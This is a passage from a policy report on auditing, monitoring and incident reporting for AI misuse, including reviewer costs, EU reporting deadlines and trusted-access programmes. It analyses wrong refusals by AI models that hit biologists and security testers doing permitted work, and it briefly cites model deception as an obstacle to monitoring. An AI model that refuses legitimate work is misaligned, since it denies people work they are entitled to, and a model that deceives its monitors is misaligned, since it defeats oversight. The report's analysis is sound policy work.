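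Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a more agreeable one the following year. There are few frontier developers, so an audit firm whose only clients were three of them, paying equal fees, would lose a third of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audits before the companies collapsed in scandal.

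Standard contracts could make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Companies could also pay into a common fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors and paying them from it. The New York bill takes a middle course, in which companies would still choose their reviewers, but from 2029 only among those the state has accredited. The state could withdraw the accreditation, and the reviewer, not the developer, would publish the summary of its findings.

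Career plans can also create conflicts of interest, because few people have the necessary expertise and an auditor who hopes to work for the audited company next year has a reason to be lenient. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues shows how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't show that the report is biased. The New York bill would let the state impose a waiting period before reviewers can take jobs with developers.

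Government auditors would not depend for money on the AI companies they audit, but Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also argue that leaving audits entirely to governments would concentrate too much power over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from this arrangement.

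### Who reads the conversations

An auditor can't judge whether a flag was correct without knowing what the user wrote, but users have not agreed to let another company read their conversations. The Illinois text lets developers protect their secrets by making auditors read documents on the premises and restricting notes and copies. The same precautions could protect users' conversations. Developers could also remove names and let auditors read only the cases in their sample.

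For large samples, auditors could run their own classifier inside the company's systems and take away only the totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Such summaries would protect privacy, but if the company's own model writes them, the auditor is again relying on the company. Where a customer has zero data retention, there are no past conversations to sample, and the auditor can only attack the service or plant cases. If the records are in the customer's own cloud, the auditor also needs the customer's permission.

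### Objections to compulsory audits

Confidentiality is also an argument against audits in general. A detailed account of a monitor's weak points would help criminals, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept this but reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under strict conditions. The full report can go to the board and, in some cases, the regulator, while the public gets a shorter version.

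A harder objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit these systems well. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anthropic relaxed its retention rule for its strongest models after less than three months, so a yearly audit could easily describe arrangements that no longer exist. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop being true. They also propose automatic checks and reviews after major changes, between full audits.

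In California the disagreement is mainly about timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only against fairly blatant violations. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating companies' claims, but warn against acting too early.

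That warning applies more to rules that prescribe a particular safeguard than to audits. An audit produces the kind of evidence that Singer and colleagues want lawmakers to have, and a regulator can change the required tests each year. California could begin by requiring only that a company let an outsider plant test cases and publish how many the company handled correctly.

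## What monitoring and reporting cost

Reviewers, incident reports and audits cost money. Monitoring also reduces privacy and leads to wrong refusals, mostly for people who have never misused a model.

| Who | Main costs |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Computing, reviewers, investigators, incident reports and audits |
| Deployers | Keeping logs, informing providers and authorities, interruptions when a provider suspends an account |
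| Small firms | Much the same fixed costs as large firms, spread over less revenue |
| Customers and their users | Less privacy, wrong refusals, identity checks and probably higher prices |
| Regulators | Staff to read reports and check companies, and systems to receive reports |

### The work of reviewing flags

The invented service with 10 million exchanges a day produced about 5,000 flags a day, nine of them correct. If people reviewed every flag and spent three minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 reviewers working eight-hour days. To cover weekends with reviewers who work five days a week, the provider would need about 44, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

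The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses a wage of €36.50 an hour for mid-level compliance or security staff. At that rate, the reviewers would cost about €3.3 million a year, and finding each real case would take 28 hours and cost roughly €1,000.

If a second automated stage removes 90% of the flags, three reviewers can handle the rest for about €330,000 a year. But three minutes is enough to read one exchange, not to investigate an account, and the remaining flags are probably the hardest to judge.

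| Flags that reach a person each day | Minutes per flag | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 250 | 31 |
| 500 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| 500 | 20 | 167 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1,667 | 208 |

Round-the-clock coverage also sets a minimum team size, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. The thief in the stolen-key example started at 01:17, so a provider with three reviewers working office hours would not have seen the flag until morning.

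Sidhu and colleagues expect that as systems grow, it will become harder to catch incidents without overloading staff with alerts. A provider can reduce the load by raising the flagging threshold. This saves money immediately, but the extra misuse it lets through may never show up in the company's figures.

### What the official estimates count

The best-known cost figures for the EU AI Act come from a 2020 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. It estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance. The estimate covers record-keeping and human oversight, which can help against misuse, but also requirements on training data, information for users, accuracy and robustness.

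A European Commission cost table gives lower figures: €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements, with recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000, and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. One version of the impact assessment received a negative opinion from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed AI Act, used the CEPS study to claim that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 and could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the study's 17% figure applies only to companies that previously met none of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of all AI systems. Counting only a tenth of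 the investment would reduce the €30 billion to about €3 billion, and existing good practice would reduce it further.

The €400,000 figure was closer to the CEPS study's own estimates, which were €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left these costs out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI already had such a system, and said that including them would be "misleading".

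Under Article 17 of the Act, the omitted quality management system has to include procedures for monitoring a product after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's low figures therefore leave out much of what a company without such procedures would have to pay for. At the top of the CEPS range, the first year would cost about 40% of revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, but 0.004% for one with €10 billion. The small software firm with the coding assistant would avoid this cost because its product is not normally a high-risk system.

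All these estimates date from before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, so they don't cover the duties of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic under Article 55.

A single incident report is much cheaper. The European Commission assumes 12 hours of staff time, or about €440, for a report under EU cybersecurity and data-protection laws. The estimate excludes lawyers and software. Small and medium-sized firms that the Commission consulted put the cost at €500 to €35,000. Neither figure covers reports under the AI Act. A report on AI misuse could well take longer than 12 hours if the provider has to reconstruct weeks of conversations across many accounts.

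There seem to be no comparable estimates of what the American state laws cost each company, and most of the evidence is lawyers' opinion. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster predicts that companies will struggle to meet New York's 72-hour deadline because they will still be working out what happened. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper expects a developer that already complies with California's law to be "most of the way there". If he is right, complying with New York's law will cost that developer much less than complying with California's did.

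Regulators also need staff. The Commission's table allowed for between one and 25 full-time employees per member state, a range too wide for planning a budget. Under the narrower American trigger suggested earlier, the accounts in Anthropic's cyber study would lead to at most 16 reports a week, enough work for about three people if each report takes one working day. New York's amendments make large frontier developers share the regulator's costs of administering their disclosure statements, according to a Cybersecurity Law Report description written before the amendments passed.

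### What practitioners told NIST

Cost estimates don't explain why some companies monitor less than they could. For their March 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' explanations at three online workshops in April and May 2025. They combined these with excerpts from 87 papers released by June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

Participants said that monitoring lacks trusted standards, so a company can't easily tell whether its methods are good enough. Logs are split across distributed infrastructure. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and one participant warned that an organisation without them could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Another described months of paperwork before a study involving people could begin.

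Participants also mentioned pressure to release products quickly. One said developers need customers to support monitoring, since otherwise nobody has a reason to pay for "the extra feature". The lack of standards probably makes this worse, because customers who can't compare providers' monitoring have little reason to pay more for the better one.

The workshop report is a useful list of obstacles but weak evidence of how much each one matters. NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. All the speakers are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint came from a leading AI company or a university. Academic researchers were the largest group at the biggest workshop (about 84 of 157 participants), although participants described their own roles and could choose several. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but the attendance figures for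 the three workshops add up to 216.

The study also did not measure costs. It covers every kind of monitoring, from software faults to effects on society, and the only obstacle it lists specifically for security is detecting deception by the model itself. It therefore provides little information about the difficulties specific to catching deceptive users.

### One break-in under four sets of rules

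Reporting takes more paperwork when several laws cover the same incident. The European Commission cites a survey in which 82% of organisations said they had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% said they had to notify five. It gives the example of a financial institution that also sells security services and suffers a breach of personal data.

Suppose that in 2028 such a bank has just introduced its own AI system for judging loan applications, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. An intruder takes over an employee's account, uses the system to copy applicants' files, and disrupts both the bank and its security service. The bank notices at 09:00 on 1 March and classifies the incident as major at 13:00. Assume the incident is serious enough to report under all four laws, and that the theft counts as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act.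 NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity law.

| Law | Recipient | Reports and latest deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (finance) | Financial supervisor | First notice by 17:00 on 1 March; intermediate report by 17:00 on 4 March; final report by 4 April |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning by 09:00 on 2 March; fuller notice by 09:00 on 4 March; final report by 4 April |
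| GDPR (data protection) | Data-protection authority | Notice by 09:00 on 4 March |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority | Report by 16 March |

The bank has to send eight reports in about five weeks, and also tell the applicants if the theft puts them at high risk. It may have to deal with only three authorities, because the AI Act generally makes the financial supervisor responsible for banks' high-risk systems. If the bank had built its system on another company's general-purpose model, that company might have to send its own report to the AI Office.

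At €440 for each law, the reports would cost €1,760, which is trivial for a bank. The timing is a bigger burden. Five of the eight reports are due by the afternoon of 4 March, and the Commission notes that the people writing them are usually also dealing with the attack. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) proposes extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, which would move one of the five to the next day.

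### A single place to report

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an EU-wide reporting portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would report an incident once, and the portal would pass the report to the right authorities. This proposal is separate from the part of the Digital Omnibus that changed the AI Act in July 2026. The portal would accept reports under DORA, NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, but not the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asks lawmakers to add the AI Act.

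The Commission estimates that the portal would halve the cost of reporting and save companies €41.5 million a year. This assumes that each of 160,000 organisations reports 1.18 incidents a year. In 2024, ENISA's database received only 1,340 reports, and at that level the saving would be €294,800. The portal would cost €6 million to build. Excluding the cost of the eight people needed to run it, the savings would cover that in less than two months at the higher figure, or about 20 years at the lower one.

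The higher figure relies on a survey by Cloudflare, which sells security services, and many of the incidents companies mentioned were probably too minor to report. The Commission hopes easier reporting will lead to more reports, in which case the lower figure would understate the portal's value.

Adding another law, such as the AI Act, would cost about €500,000. If this saved €220 per report, it would take nearly 2,300 AI incident reports to recover the cost. A better reason to include the AI Act is that companies would have one fewer system to deal with during an attack.

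France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). It argues that most organisations work in only one or a few countries and already trust their national response teams, which help victims as well as receive reports. It also warns that a central collection of 27 countries' weaknesses would attract attackers. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission's presentation *Digital Omnibus* (2026) had answered part of this by saying that the portal could work without storing the reports centrally and that companies would keep their direct contact with national authorities. CENTR, which represents national internet domain registries, objects that the portal would mainly help a limited number of companies, mostly from outside the EU.

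In October 2026 the member states agreed on a compromise under which each country would have its own entry point and the EU would run only an information service (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

A national entry point would help a bank that operates in one country almost as much as an EU portal would. A bank in five countries might still have to use five entry points, although the member states also want common rules for cross-border reports, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

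Neither plan would by itself change what companies have to report or when, so the bank in the example would still face the same deadlines. Lawmakers could help it more by letting it file one short notice within 24 hours for all four laws and send the details later. The six governments also want deadlines and templates to match more closely. The Commission's portal would only forward reports, so it would not connect a dozen small break-ins by the same gang.

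### Private conversations and self-censorship

Reviewers who check 5,000 flags a day read about 1.8 million exchanges a year, nearly all of them from people who did nothing wrong. A second automated stage that removes 90% of the flags reduces this to about 180,000. For users, this reduction may matter more than the money the provider saves.

Some of what the reviewers read will be very personal. Rao and colleagues say that models increasingly handle private information, for example in therapy apps. One analysis they cite found that software for detecting personal details mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit conversations.

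Monitoring gives users reason to be cautious, even when providers offer real protections. Providers can point out that a classifier scans most of the traffic and a person sees only a small part. They can also restrict and log staff access, or leave the records with the customer. But since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, users also know that a provider may pass a conversation to the police.

People may avoid asking a monitored AI system about drugs, abuse or extremism, even when an answer would help them. It is unclear how often this happens, because logs don't include questions people decide not to ask. The clearest example of caution so far is Microsoft, which restricted its staff's use of Anthropic's strongest models when Anthropic required 30-day data retention.

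Anthropic changed that requirement in June and September 2026, which could help researchers measure the effect. They could compare how often employees asked about sensitive subjects before and after each change, using only totals from customers who agreed to take part. The comparison would show little if most employees never heard about the changes.

Strict monitoring at work could also lead employees to move sensitive questions to private accounts, which their employer doesn't monitor. Participants in NIST's workshops said that companies often don't know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts and devices.

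### Security testers and biologists

Wrong refusals mostly affect people whose honest work resembles misuse. At the 4.7% wrong-refusal rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a biologist who makes 40 harmless requests a day would have about two refused. The real number may be lower, because ordinary laboratory questions are probably less sensitive than those in the test.

Security testers can argue that these limits harm defenders more than attackers. A criminal can get around them with a stolen key or an open-weight model, while a hospital's security team will usually obey the rules and lose time. This argument is strong for routine security work, where defenders need to find a weakness before criminals do, but weaker for the most dangerous biology, where one correct refusal could matter more than thousands of wasted hours.

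A trusted-access programme, such as OpenAI's for security researchers and life-science organisations, is meant to distinguish legitimate researchers from people who would misuse the system. Researchers apply, and the provider checks who they are and what they work on before loosening their limits.

Vetting researchers takes staff time but can also save it. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply and each check takes two hours, for a total of 20,000 hours. If looser limits for the accepted researchers prevent 2,000 of the 5,000 daily flags, reviewers save 100 hours a day, and after 200 days the time saved equals the time spent on vetting.

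The programme works less well for people without an employer to vouch for them, such as students, independent researchers and self-taught security testers. It also gives criminals a reason to steal an approved researcher's account or apply under a false identity. Providers therefore need to keep monitoring approved accounts, so honest researchers give up more privacy than other users in exchange for fewer refusals.

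There seem to be no public figures on how many researchers apply to these programmes, how many are turned down, how long applicants wait, or how often approved accounts are later involved in misuse. A provider could publish all four without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
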